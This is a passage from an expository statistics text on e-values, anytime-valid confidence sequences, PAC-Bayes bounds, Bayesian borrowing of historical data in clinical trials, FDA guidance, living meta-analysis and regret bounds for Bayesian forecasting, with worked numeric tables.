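| Flat prior again, Beta(1, 1) | 0.776 | 0.396 | 0.307 |

One calculation on all 30 tosses also gives 0.634. Starting the second batch from the flat prior again is just as valid, because that prior does not depend on the second batch either. But it spreads half the capital over coins that favour tails, which the first batch had made unlikely. Chugg and colleagues call a method dynamically consistent when the pooled value equals the product. Bayes factors have this property if the analyst uses the posterior from one batch as the prior for the next, but products of e-values in general do not.

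All these values are below 1, so 19 heads in 30 tosses are no evidence against a fair coin here. A Bayesian who began with even odds would go further and conclude from the value 0.634 that the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favor of a fair coin.

The analyst must choose the prior for each batch before seeing that batch. If the gambler could pick the best-fitting rival value after seeing ten tosses, the average "capital" with a fair coin would be 4.66 instead of 1. A PAC-Bayes learner who uses a posterior as the prior for the same data makes the same mistake. Computing both rows of the table and reporting the larger product would also be wrong, but the analyst could decide in advance to report their average.

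### From the prior to a confidence sequence

The gambler can play a separate game against every possible value of θ, with the same prior in each. By Bayes' theorem, the capital in the game against θ is

m(x) / p(x | θ) = p(θ) / p(θ | x)

which is the prior density at θ divided by the posterior density. The analyst keeps the values against which the gambler has less than 1/α:

C_t = { θ : p(θ) < (1/α) p(θ | x₁, …, x_t) }

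By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital in the game against the true value ever reaches 1/α is at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, all the sets C₁, C₂, … contain the true value, which makes them a confidence sequence. At the 95% level, a value drops out when its posterior density falls to a twentieth of its prior density. For the coin with 19 heads in 30 tosses, the set runs from 0.36 to 0.86, compared with a credible interval from 0.45 to 0.78.

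A credible interval leaves out values with little posterior probability, even if they had little only because of the prior. The confidence sequence compares each value with its own starting point. For normal observations with variance 1, sample mean x̄ and a standard normal prior, a formula in Grünwald (2023), *The E-Posterior*, gives the set

|θ − x̄| < √( [ 2 ln(1/α) + ln(n + 1) + n x̄²/(n + 1) ] / n )

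The term n x̄²/(n + 1) widens the set as the sample mean moves away from the prior mean. With a single observation at 4, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.61 to 3.39, while this set runs from 0.17 to 7.83. If the true mean is 4, the credible interval contains it in only 11% of repeated samples, and the set contains it in 99.7%. The set's coverage after one observation is at least 99.5% for every true mean, and the excess over 95% leaves room for errors at later looks.

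| Observations | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence, sample mean 0 | Confidence sequence, sample mean 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±1.96 | ±2.59 | ±3.83 |
| 10 | ±0.62 | ±0.92 | ±1.51 |
| 100 | ±0.196 | ±0.326 | ±0.514 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0196 | ±0.0390 | ±0.0559 |

With 100 observations and a well-placed prior, the set is 66% wider than the ordinary interval. It would need about 305 observations to be as narrow as the ordinary interval is with 100. That is a large drawback for an analyst who checks the data only once, but the ordinary interval does not keep its 95% coverage if the analyst checks repeatedly.

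A wider prior makes the set slightly wider when the sample mean is near zero and much narrower when it is far from zero. If the prior has variance 16 instead of 1, the set at 100 observations is ±0.366 when the sample mean is 0 and ±0.379 when it is 4.

### Null hypotheses with more than one member

So far, each game has been against a single distribution. A hypothesis such as "this coin does not favour heads" allows every θ up to 0.5, and an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under each of them. An ordinary Bayes factor also puts a prior on the null hypothesis. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that its expected value is 1 under the average of the null distributions, which is weaker than the e-value requirement.

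A single coin toss shows the difference. Suppose the probability of heads has a flat prior from 0 to 0.5 under the null hypothesis and from 0.5 to 1 under the alternative. The average probability of heads is then 0.25 under the null and 0.75 under the alternative, so the Bayes factor for the alternative over the null is 3 after heads and 1/3 after tails.

| Statistic | Heads | Tails | Expected value if θ = 0.25 | Expected value if θ = 0.5 |
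| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bayes factor | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Universal inference | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Bayes factor with the null prior entirely at 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

If the coin is exactly fair, the gambler with the ordinary Bayes factor expects to gain 67% on the first toss. With unlimited looks, this Bayes factor is certain to reach 20 eventually. The trials that Massonnaud and colleagues simulated had the same weakness, because their rule compared the posterior probabilities of a positive and a negative effect.

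Universal inference, a method from 2020, divides instead by the highest probability that any member of the null hypothesis gives to the data. The result never exceeds the likelihood ratio against the true member, so its expected value is at most 1. The method works for very complicated hypotheses, but it can give weaker evidence than necessary. In the table, the Bayes factor with its null prior at 0.5 is at least as large for both outcomes and is still valid.

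Chugg and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, each prior on the alternative has exactly one matching prior on the null hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor an e-value. The analyst can therefore base the prior on the alternative on real beliefs, but not the prior on the null. The default t test is an exception because its usual prior on the standard deviation already makes the Bayes factor an e-process. Computing the best e-value separately at each sample size does not always produce an e-process.

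Sometimes a direct bet avoids the need for a prior on an unknown rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compares two treatments using pairs of patients, one on each treatment. If only the patient on the new treatment responds, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only the other patient responds, it is multiplied by 1 − λ, and otherwise it stays the same. When the treatments are equally good, the two unequal outcomes have the same probability, so the bet is fair whatever the common response rate is.

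### When the model is wrong

A bad prior reduces precision, but a wrong likelihood can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the gambler tests whether a normal mean is 0, uses 1 as the rival value and assumes a variance of 1. If the mean really is 0 but the variance is 2, the expected capital grows by 65% with each observation. Ville's inequality then guarantees only a false rejection rate of at most 22%, instead of 5%. Grünwald's results also assume a correct model, so they protect only against a poor prior on its parameters.

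Bets that assume less about the data are safer here. If every observation lies between 0 and 1 and the null hypothesis fixes only their mean, μ, the gambler can multiply the capital by 1 + λ(X − μ) after each observation X. As long as λ depends only on earlier data and is small enough to keep the capital from going negative, the capital is an e-process for every distribution with that mean. This bet doesn't use a likelihood, so it can't fail because the likelihood is wrong. It still requires the observations to have mean μ under the null hypothesis, which could stop being true if the population changes over time.

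### Decisions after the data are in

The posterior density divided by the prior density is also the basis of Grünwald's *e-posterior*, which is meant for decisions as well as intervals. For each θ, the e-posterior is the reciprocal of an e-value against θ. Unlike a probability distribution, it does not have to add up to 1.

Let L(θ, a) be the loss from action a if θ is the truth. A Bayesian averages this loss over the posterior, which is the same as averaging the loss times p(θ | x)/p(θ) over the prior. Grünwald replaces the average with a maximum:

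R(a) = max over θ of [ p(θ | x) / p(θ) ] × L(θ, a)

R(a) is at least as large as the expression evaluated at the true value θ*. Dividing the actual loss by R(a) therefore gives at most p(θ*) / p(θ* | x), which is an e-value and so has a mean of at most 1. Over repeated samples, the ratio of the actual loss to the reported bound thus averages at most 1. This holds for every prior and every nonnegative loss, including a loss the analyst chooses after seeing the data.

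In the normal example with squared error as the loss, an observation of 0 gives an estimate of 0 and a bound of 1.04, about twice the Bayesian's expected loss of 0.5. An observation of 4 gives an estimate of 4 and a bound of 57, while the Bayesian estimates 2 and still expects a loss of 0.5. If the true mean is 4, the Bayesian's actual loss is 4, eight times the expected loss. A bound of 57 is too large to be useful, but it does show that the prior and the data disagree. Other e-values give tighter bounds than the prior-to-posterior ratio. Grünwald concedes that the guarantee may sometimes be weaker than one would like, and calls this the main open problem. Because the guarantee limits the mean ratio of loss to bound to at most 1, a loss can still, in rare cases, be many times larger than its bound.

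The freedom to choose the loss late matters when a result leads to an unplanned decision. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2024) imagines health officials who test a vaccine and can then vaccinate people over 60, people over 40 or everyone. If the vaccine does not work well enough, these actions lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500 times the limit that the officials set on their average loss. They might take the strongest action for which the p-value times the loss stays within the limit. With a useless vaccine, their expected loss is then 2.6 times the limit, and adding more actions can make it grow without bound. If they instead take the strongest action for which the loss divided by an e-value stays within the limit, the loss is never more than the e-value times the limit, so its average stays within the limit. However, statisticians have developed p-values since the 1930s and e-values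 systematically only since 2019, so many problems still lack a good e-value.

### PAC-Bayes bounds at every sample size

The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound used Markov's inequality at one sample size. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, replace it with Ville's. Their recipe has four steps:

1. For each prediction rule, find a process that starts at 1, stays nonnegative and does not grow on average, and that becomes large if the rule's empirical loss is far below its true loss.
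2. Average these processes over the prior. The average has the same properties.
3. Use change of measure to replace the prior by any posterior, at the cost of the KL divergence.
4. Apply Ville's inequality to the average, which makes the bound hold for all sample sizes and all posteriors at once.

For losses between 0 and 1, an older bound by Olivier Catoni limits the gap between the expected and the empirical loss at a fixed sample size n to

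λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

where the analyst chooses λ in advance. The new version holds at every sample size t:

λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) × n / (λt)

The two are identical at t = n, so the extra validity has no downside there. At other sample sizes, the choice of λ matters. The table uses a rule with a prior mass of 1/1000, 95% confidence, and a λ that is best for 1,000 points.

| Points so far | Time-uniform bound on the gap | Best fixed-time bound planned for that size |
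| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.387 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

The bound stops improving much after a few thousand points because its first term does not depend on t. An analyst who expects a long stream can prepare several values of λ and divide the error probability among them. The earlier PAC-Bayes-kl bound needs a different kind of process, which runs backwards in time. Chugg and colleagues' versions of such bounds are looser than the fixed-size versions by at most a constant factor and a term that grows like ln ln t, and are no looser if they only have to hold from some planned sample size onwards. Their bounds that use a forward-running process also allow dependent data and loss functions that change over time, with the expected loss given the past replacing the fixed expected loss.

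The learner may therefore change the posterior after every observation, publish a new bound each time and stop at will, without dividing δ among the reports. But the prior stays fixed, so the KL term measures the posterior's whole distance from it. This solves the problem of repeated looks but not that of replacing the prior, which Wu and colleagues address. The coin example does not contradict this, because the 0.634 obtained by passing on its posteriors is the value the original prior gives on all 30 tosses.

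### What the guarantee costs in a trial

A test that must remain valid at every moment usually has less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with up to 200 patients on each treatment and 20 equally spaced looks at the data. The response rate was 30% with the old treatment and 45% with the new one. The allowed one-sided error was 2.5%, so the e-process had to reach 40. Its power was 72.3%, compared with 86.1% for a group-sequential design of the O'Brien–Fleming type. Both designs used about 140 patients per treatment on average, so the e-process did not make up for its lower power by stopping earlier.

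The difference depends mainly on how large the effect is. Sokolova and Sokolov ran further simulations with the same number of patients and looks:

| Response rates, old and new treatment | Power of the e-process | Power of the group-sequential design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 40% | 29% | 53% |
| 10% and 20% | 62% | 79% |
| 30% and 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% and 30% | 98% | 99.9% |

In the main simulation, the e-process had an actual type I error rate of 1.2%, about half the 2.5% allowed. Its power depended on the size of the bets. The best fraction to bet was 0.31. Betting 0.10 gave a power of only 12%, and betting 0.50 gave 59%. A poor guess about the effect cannot raise the error rate above 2.5%, but it can leave the trial with too little power to be useful.

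Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the e-process has more power than the group-sequential boundary, 75% compared with 10%, if researchers look after every pair of patients. This reversal is doubtful because the boundary was miscalibrated, with a type I error of 4.3% instead of 2.5%. By the usual normal approximation, a correct boundary for continuous looks ends at z = 2.24 instead of 2.14 and would still have a power of about 86% in this trial.

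Early stopping can partly offset this drawback when the true effect is larger than planned. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) studies surveys in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied features. In its simulations, a true effect 25% larger than planned was enough for early stopping to save more than 20% of the planned sample on average.

Much of the lost power comes from betting as if the trial could go on forever. The usual bets maximize the long-run growth of the capital, so they never risk all of it. Baas and colleagues studied early cancer trials in which every patient gets the same treatment. They computed the best bets for a known maximum trial size by working backwards from the last patient. The resulting designs outperformed the growth-maximizing e-values and were competitive with standard designs. Their capital falls to zero when success has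 become impossible, as in a trial that needs 20 responses in 50 patients and has 9 after the first 40.

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, start from any valid test with a fixed sample size N. At each moment, they compute the probability under the null hypothesis that the test will end in a rejection, given the data so far. This probability starts at α. Dividing it by α gives an e-process that starts at 1 and ends at 1/α if the original test rejects or 0 if it does not. In their example with 100 normal observations, the ordinary z-test has 91% power. A sequential likelihood-ratio test has 79% power if it is given the true effect and 47% if the effect must be learned from the data.

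"Free" refers to the power at observation N. In Koning and van Meer's example, the probability of rejection passed 99.9% after observation 77 but could not reach 1 before the last observation, because a single extreme value might still reverse the result. The analyst can stop at 99.9% by accepting an error rate of up to 5%/0.999, or 5.005%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also builds its tests on predicting the final decision. These tests needed at most about 2% more observations to match the fixed-sample test, whereas existing methods often need nearly twice as many. In one comparison, the predictive test had 91% power and a typical e-process had 44%.

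### The link with adaptive designs

Medical statisticians had a way to change a trial midway long before e-values were named. In an adaptive design, researchers use the first-stage data to compute a conditional error A, the type I error rate they can still allow in the second stage. The average of A under the null hypothesis must be at most α. The researchers can then choose any second stage whose false rejection rate is at most A.

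Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that this is formally equivalent to testing with e-values. The first-stage e-value is A/α, where A is the conditional error. The second-stage e-value is 1/A if the second stage rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it does not, so the product is either 1/α or 0. Conversely, an e-process with capital M gives a conditional error of αM, capped at 1. For example, if the e-process is at 4 and α is 5%, the researchers may switch to any new test at the 20% level for the remaining patients.

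The two traditions use the allowed error differently. Adaptive designs aim to use all of it by the end, which gives them more power but leaves none for continuing after a failure. E-value tests usually keep some capital, so a trial that ends with an e-value of 15 instead of the required 20 can still continue. Brannath and Fischer show that when the null distribution is fully known, researchers can often improve an e-value test by using the error it leaves over. That makes sense if the trial will certainly end on schedule, but if more patients may follow, the trial needs the remaining capital to continue.

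## Carry results from one study into the next

Most clinical trials follow earlier ones. A company may test a drug in a small trial before a large one, or in adults before children. A Bayesian would use the posterior from the earlier trial as the prior for the new one. Statisticians call this *borrowing*. Borrowing is most attractive when patients are scarce, as with rare diseases, but patients in the earlier trial may differ from those in the new one.

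Suppose an old trial with 100 patients estimated a drug's benefit, θ, at 0.2. A new trial will also have 100 patients. In both trials, outcomes are normally distributed around θ with variance 1. The null hypothesis is that θ is zero or less, and the researchers will declare success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. With a flat starting prior, the old trial alone puts this probability at 97.7%. If the analysis gives the old data full weight, the drug meets the criterion for success before the new trial begins.

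### Two ways to discount old data

A *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data, x₀, to a power δ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | x₀, δ) ∝ p(x₀ | θ)^δ p(θ)

Setting δ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting δ = 0 ignores the old data. In the example, δ = 1/2 makes the 100 old patients count as 50. The prior for the new trial then has mean 0.2 and variance 1/50, and the probability of a benefit starts at 92%.

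A fixed δ gives the old data the same weight even if the new data contradict them. An adaptive power prior sets δ based on the new data. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) considers a drug to which 12 of 40 adults responded and a new trial in 40 children. The paper sets δ to the value that makes the children's results most probable. The adult data then get full weight if 9 to 16 children respond, and less weight outside that range.

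A *robust mixture prior* combines a prior based on the old data, with weight w, and a vague prior, with weight 1 − w. Bayes' theorem updates the weight according to how well each part predicted the new data:

w′ = w m_old(x) / ( w m_old(x) + (1 − w) m_vague(x) )

Here m(x) is the probability of the new data averaged over that part of the prior. In the example, the old data count as 50 patients, the vague part has mean 0.2 and variance 1, and the weights start equal.

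| Estimate from the new trial | Weight left on the old data |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 0 | 75% |
| −0.2 | 30% |
| −0.4 | 2% |

The mixture discards the old data when the conflict is large. But if the drug is useless, the new estimate will usually be within 0.2 of zero, and an estimate of exactly zero still leaves 75% of the weight on the old data. The discounting therefore only partly protects against a false success.

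### What borrowing does to the error rates

With the old data counting as 50 patients, the posterior mean is (100ȳ + 10)/150, where ȳ is the new estimate, and the posterior variance is 1/150. The probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5% when

(100ȳ + 10) / √150 > 1.96

which means that ȳ is above 0.140. The ordinary test requires 0.196.

| Rule | Success if the new estimate exceeds | Type I error at θ = 0 | Power at θ = 0.2 |
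| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test | 0.196 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Old data count as 50 patients | 0.140 | 8.1% | 73% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.155 | 6.1% | 68% |
| Sceptical prior with mean 0, worth 50 patients | 0.240 | 0.8% | 34% |
| Old data count as 50 patients, threshold raised to 99.2% | 0.196 | 2.5% | 52% |

Priors that favour the drug raise both the power and the type I error, and sceptical priors lower both, as *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) also reports. In the last row, the researchers raised the required posterior probability until the type I error returned to 2.5%. The rule is then identical to the ordinary test, so the old data have no influence on the decision.

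*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) proposes comparing a borrowing rule with an ordinary test run at the same inflated error rate. An ordinary test at the 8.1% level also has 73% power here, so the extra power comes entirely from the higher error rate, which researchers could have chosen without any old data. The old data might, however, give them a reason to accept that higher rate.

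### Why strict control leaves no room for a gain

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed in a 2019 article that this happens with every method of borrowing, including the adaptive ones. The old data are already known when the new trial begins, so any rule for combining them with the new data amounts to a list of new results that count as a success. Under strict control, these results can have a total probability of at most 2.5% if the drug is useless.

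The ordinary test fills the list from the highest estimate downwards, which gives it the greatest possible power for that 2.5%, whatever the true benefit is. This is because the higher the new estimate, the more probable it is under any given benefit relative to no benefit. Statisticians call such a test *uniformly most powerful*. A borrowing rule with the same error rate can at best match its power.

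The argument has three conditions:

- The old data are fixed, so the error rate refers only to repetitions of the new trial.
- The error rate must stay below the limit at every parameter value that the null hypothesis allows.
- A uniformly most powerful test exists. It does for one-sided tests of a normal mean with known variance or of a single response rate, and for some comparisons of two groups.

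In many two-sided problems, no single test is most powerful against every alternative, but there is a most powerful test among *unbiased* tests, which are at least as likely to reject the null hypothesis when it is false as when it is true. Borrowing from earlier studies then either raises the type I error or makes the test biased.

In the trial with 40 children, the null hypothesis is a response rate of 20% or less, and the limit on the type I error rate is 5%. Success normally requires a posterior probability above 95% that the response rate is higher than 20%.

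| Use of the adult data | Responders needed | Type I error | Power if the rate is 30% | Threshold that restores control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% | 95% |
| Power prior, δ = 1/2 | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 97% |
| Robust mixture, equal weights | 12 | 8.8% | 56% | 98% |
| Adaptive power prior | 11 | 16.1% | 69% | 99% |

With the thresholds in the last column, every method requires 13 responders and has 42% power. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also try a deliberately absurd method that borrows only if the response rates in adults and children are identical. After recalibration, it declares success with 12 responders but not with 13, 14 or 15, and has less power than the ordinary test.

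Basket trials, which test one drug in several related diseases, are an exception. No single test is best for every combination of diseases in which the drug might work. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the combinations that matter and optimizing power for those. It adds that most borrowing methods do not control the type I error, so researchers who need strict control may do better with a standard method for multiple tests.

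Old data can also help plan the new trial without affecting the test. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes a blood pressure drug for which a standard calculation requires 190 patients per group to detect a 5 mmHg reduction with 90% power. Earlier data suggest a reduction of about 10 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 5. Averaged over that prior, the power is 91% with 190 patients per group and still 86% with 100. If the prior is wrong and the true reduction is 5 mmHg, the smaller trial has only 65% power, but its type I error rate is unchanged.

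### Accepting a higher error rate

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would rather give up strict control of the type I error rate than stop borrowing from earlier data. A real trial has only one true effect, and if the old data are a good guide to it, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely. The planners of Tigris, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, take this view in *Bayesian methods*. They acknowledge that their prior, based on an earlier trial, raises the type I error rate, and that a stricter threshold would remove the gain in power. To them, objecting to the higher error rate amounts to objecting to the use of any favourable prior.

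Instead of controlling the error strictly, researchers can limit the *average* error. This works best when they borrow historical data on only the control treatment. If the new control patients do better than the historical ones, pooling the two groups makes the control treatment look worse than it is and the new drug look better by comparison. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting error rate. The table applies it to a trial with 100 patients in each group and historical data worth 50 more control patients.

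| True control mean now, minus the historical estimate | Type I error with a 97.5% threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 75% |

In the first row, borrowing lowers the error rate and raises the power from 81% to 89% for a benefit of 0.4. This is consistent with the limit on power gains, which applies only when the error rate is strictly controlled in every row.

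*Beyond the classical type I error* (Best, Ajimi and colleagues, 2023) proposes averaging the type I error rate over a prior for the control mean. The average here is exactly 2.5% if the control means follow the prior used in the analysis. Credible intervals similarly have the right coverage on average, but both results depend on the prior being correct. If control means also drift between trials with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average error rate is 6.1%.

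A second alternative is to declare a maximum type I error rate in advance. For trials without a control group, *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider, 2022) sets the test level between the usual one and the one implied by the prior. In the first example, these levels are 2.5% and 8.1%, so giving the prior half the weight sets the level at 5.3%, with 65% power. Readers then know the error rate exactly, as long as the weight does not depend on the new data.

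When a trial borrows historical controls, Calderazzo and colleagues first find the ordinary test equivalent to the Bayesian rule, given the new control patients' results. They then keep that test's significance level between two limits, such as 1% and 7.5%. If the new controls do as well as the historical ones, the equivalent level is 3.7% and the rule is unchanged. If they do better by 0.2, the level would be 9.4%, so it is capped at 7.5%. The type I error rate then stays below 7.5% however much the control patients have changed. This is a weaker frequentist guarantee, but it does not depend on the prior being right.

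### What the US regulator accepts

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It distinguishes two kinds of Bayesian trial. The first kind uses Bayesian calculations to run a complicated adaptive design, or uses a prior with little information. In these trials, researchers can set the success threshold so that the type I error rate stays at the usual one-sided 2.5%.

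For trials that borrow information from earlier studies, FDA says this standard "may not be applicable or appropriate". If the company and the agency agree not to apply it, they can base success directly on the posterior probability of a benefit, or on the consequences of approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one. They judge the design by measures such as its power averaged over a prior and the probability that a declared success is correct.

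These probabilities depend on which effects are assumed to be common, so the agency asks companies to calculate them under several priors, including pessimistic ones. In the first example, with old data worth 50 patients, about 0.4% of declared successes would be false if true effects followed the prior used in the analysis. If true effects were centred on zero with the same spread, about 5% of declared successes would be false.

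The agency also asks companies for a strong justification for borrowing. They should explain why the old data are relevant, search for evidence systematically, include unfavourable results and fix the method in advance. This is sensible because the choice of old studies can create false successes. In the simulations in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, a robust mixture prior kept the type I error close to 2.5% when researchers used all the historical studies or a random selection of them, provided the studies did not differ too much. Selecting studies by their results raised the error, especially when there were more studies to choose from.

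The FDA advises against using the type I error to measure how strongly a prior influences a trial. It argues that judging a prior that favors a benefit by assuming there is none makes little sense, and that adaptive methods borrow little when the new effect is close to zero. The second argument holds only if the old estimate is far from zero relative to its uncertainty. In the mixture example it was not, so a new estimate of zero still left 75% of the weight on the old data. The agency still wants companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new patients, in which the share of successes is the type I error.

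For example, borrowing supported the agency's 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment made from gut bacteria that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

### Multiplying e-values across studies

The limit on power gains applies only when the old data are fixed. If the old and new trials belong to one series, the researchers can instead limit the chance of a false success over the whole series. Pooling two trials of 100 patients gives a test with a 2.5% error rate and 81% power at θ = 0.2. The pooled test is valid if the researchers planned both trials from the start and test only once.

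Researchers often use the result of the first trial to decide whether to run a second. Suppose they declare success if the first trial is significant, run a second only if the first was positive but not significant, and then test the pooled data at the 2.5% level. A drug with no effect would be declared a success in 4.1% of such series. A corrected threshold would have to account for the rule for starting the second trial, which researchers often haven't written down.

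In 2022, Judith ter Schure and Peter Grünwald proposed using e-values for *living meta-analysis*, a combined analysis of several studies that researchers update as new results arrive. Each study produces an e-value, a statistic that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and researchers multiply the e-values from all the studies. Chugg and colleagues describe each study as a round in a betting game, in which the next team stakes the capital left from earlier studies.

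As in the coin game, stopping is the same as betting nothing, and running another study is a bet with no expected gain if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, then, the decision to run another study cannot raise the expected capital, even if that decision depends on earlier results. The researchers do not need to know why a study was run, how many will follow, or whether its design depended on earlier results.

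In the example, betting on a benefit of 0.2 gives an e-value of exp(20ȳ − 2) for a trial with 100 patients and an estimate of ȳ. The old trial's estimate was 0.2, so its e-value is e², or about 7.4. To limit false successes to 2.5%, the product of the two trials' e-values must reach 40. The new trial therefore needs an e-value of at least 5.4, which requires an estimate of at least 0.184.

| How the old trial counts | Estimate needed in the new trial | Power of the new trial at θ = 0.2 |
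| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all, ordinary test | 0.196 | 52% |
| Its e-value multiplies the new one | 0.184 | 56% |
| It only suggests betting on 0.2 | 0.284 | 20% |

Given the old result, the second rule has a type I error of 3.3%, so the limit on power gains still applies to it. The 2.5% guarantee covers the whole series, including series that end after a disappointing first trial. It holds only if the researchers chose the bet on 0.2 before the old trial. If they based the bet on that trial's results, they can use it only for the new trial, as in the last row. The type I error is still controlled, but the power is poor.

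Fisher's product test, which Brannath and Fischer describe, uses the old trial more efficiently. It rejects the null hypothesis if the product of two studies' p-values is at most 0.0038, which gives an error rate of 2.5%. The old trial's p-value is 0.023, so the new trial can be tested at the 16.7% level, with 85% power. But the product test allows for exactly two trials. With e-values, a third trial of the same size can be added, which would raise the power from 56% to 82%.

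The product of e-values is evidence only against the hypothesis that the drug fails in *every* study. If the old trial was in adults and the new one is in children, a large product could show only that the drug works in adults. Multiplication cannot replace the assumption, made when borrowing with a prior, that the two groups are related.

Second, the decision to include a study may depend on earlier results but not on the study's own results. If teams publish only e-values above 1, the guarantee fails. With the bet on 0.2 and a useless drug, each study of 100 patients then multiplies the expected capital by 1.68 instead of 1. A living meta-analysis therefore needs a register that records each study before its results are known.

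## Predict one step at a time with no assumption about the data

Every guarantee so far has assumed something about how the data arise, even if only that separate observations share a mean. A forecaster who just wants to predict each observation before it arrives needs no such assumption. For every possible sequence of data, ordinary Bayesian updating limits the forecaster's *regret*, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best fixed competitor in hindsight.

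### The Bayesian mixture under logarithmic loss

Suppose eight forecasters predict the tosses of a coin, and each announces a fixed probability of heads on every toss. Their probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The *logarithmic loss* of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and two bits if it was 1/4.

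A Bayesian gives each forecaster i a prior weight w_i, updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after each toss, and forecasts with the weighted average of the eight. Multiplying the Bayesian's forecasts over all n tosses gives the mixture probability m that appeared in the numerator of the Bayes factor:

m(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_i w_i p_i(x₁, …, x_n) ≥ w_j p_j(x₁, …, x_n)

The inequality holds for any forecaster j because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as each term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

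loss of the mixture ≤ loss of forecaster j + log(1/w_j)

With eight equal weights, the last term is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. This is the limit for the whole sequence, so over a million tosses it averages 0.000003 bits per toss.

| 30 tosses | Best forecaster | Loss of the best | Loss of the mixture | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 heads and 11 tails | 60% | 28.5 bits | 30.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
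| 30 heads | 90% | 4.6 bits | 7.5 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 15 heads, then 15 tails | 40% and 60% | 30.9 bits | 32.7 bits | 1.8 bits |

The proof uses only arithmetic, so it would still hold if an opponent chose each result to make the Bayesian predict badly, or if the eight forecasters used complicated rules that changed with the data. In the last row, two forecasters tie for best and together hold a quarter of the prior weight, which lowers the limit to 2 bits. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves a general version in which the competitor is any distribution over forecasters. The extra loss is then at most the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds.

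A flat prior over all values of θ gives each value zero weight, so the simple bound is infinite. The regret is still small, because values close to the best one predict almost as well. Let C be the number of sequences with h heads in n tosses. The flat prior gives each of them a probability of 1/((n + 1)C). No fixed θ can give any of them a probability above 1/C, because they are all equally probable under θ and their probabilities add to at most 1. The regret is therefore at most log₂(n + 1), which is about 5 bits for 30 tosses and 20 bits for a million.

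A forecaster who knows that there will be exactly 30 tosses can keep the regret to 2.9 bits on every sequence, which is lower than the flat prior's worst-case regret. Polson and colleagues show that such regret-optimal methods do not in general yield e-processes, because their forecasts depend on the total number of tosses. The Bayesian mixture has somewhat higher worst-case regret, but an analyst can also use it as evidence at any stopping time.

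### Other losses and the learning rate

Many forecasts are not probabilities, and the cost of an error may be a number of mistakes or a sum of money. *Exponential weights* extends the Bayesian update to such losses. If L_i is forecaster i's total loss so far, its new weight is proportional to

w_i e^(−ηL_i)

The number η is the learning rate. When η is 1 and the loss is logarithmic loss with natural logarithms, the update becomes Bayes' theorem, as it does for the PAC-Bayes posterior of the same form.

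The short proof carries over if the learner can always find a prediction with a low enough loss. Let v_i be the current weights and ℓ_i the forecasters' losses in the current round. Whatever the outcome, the learner's loss must be at most

−(1/η) ln Σ_i v_i e^(−ηℓ_i)

When we add these bounds over all rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, so the regret against forecaster j is at most ln(1/w_j)/η. Vladimir Vovk called losses that allow this *mixable* at rate η. Logarithmic loss is mixable at rate 1, with the weighted average as the prediction.

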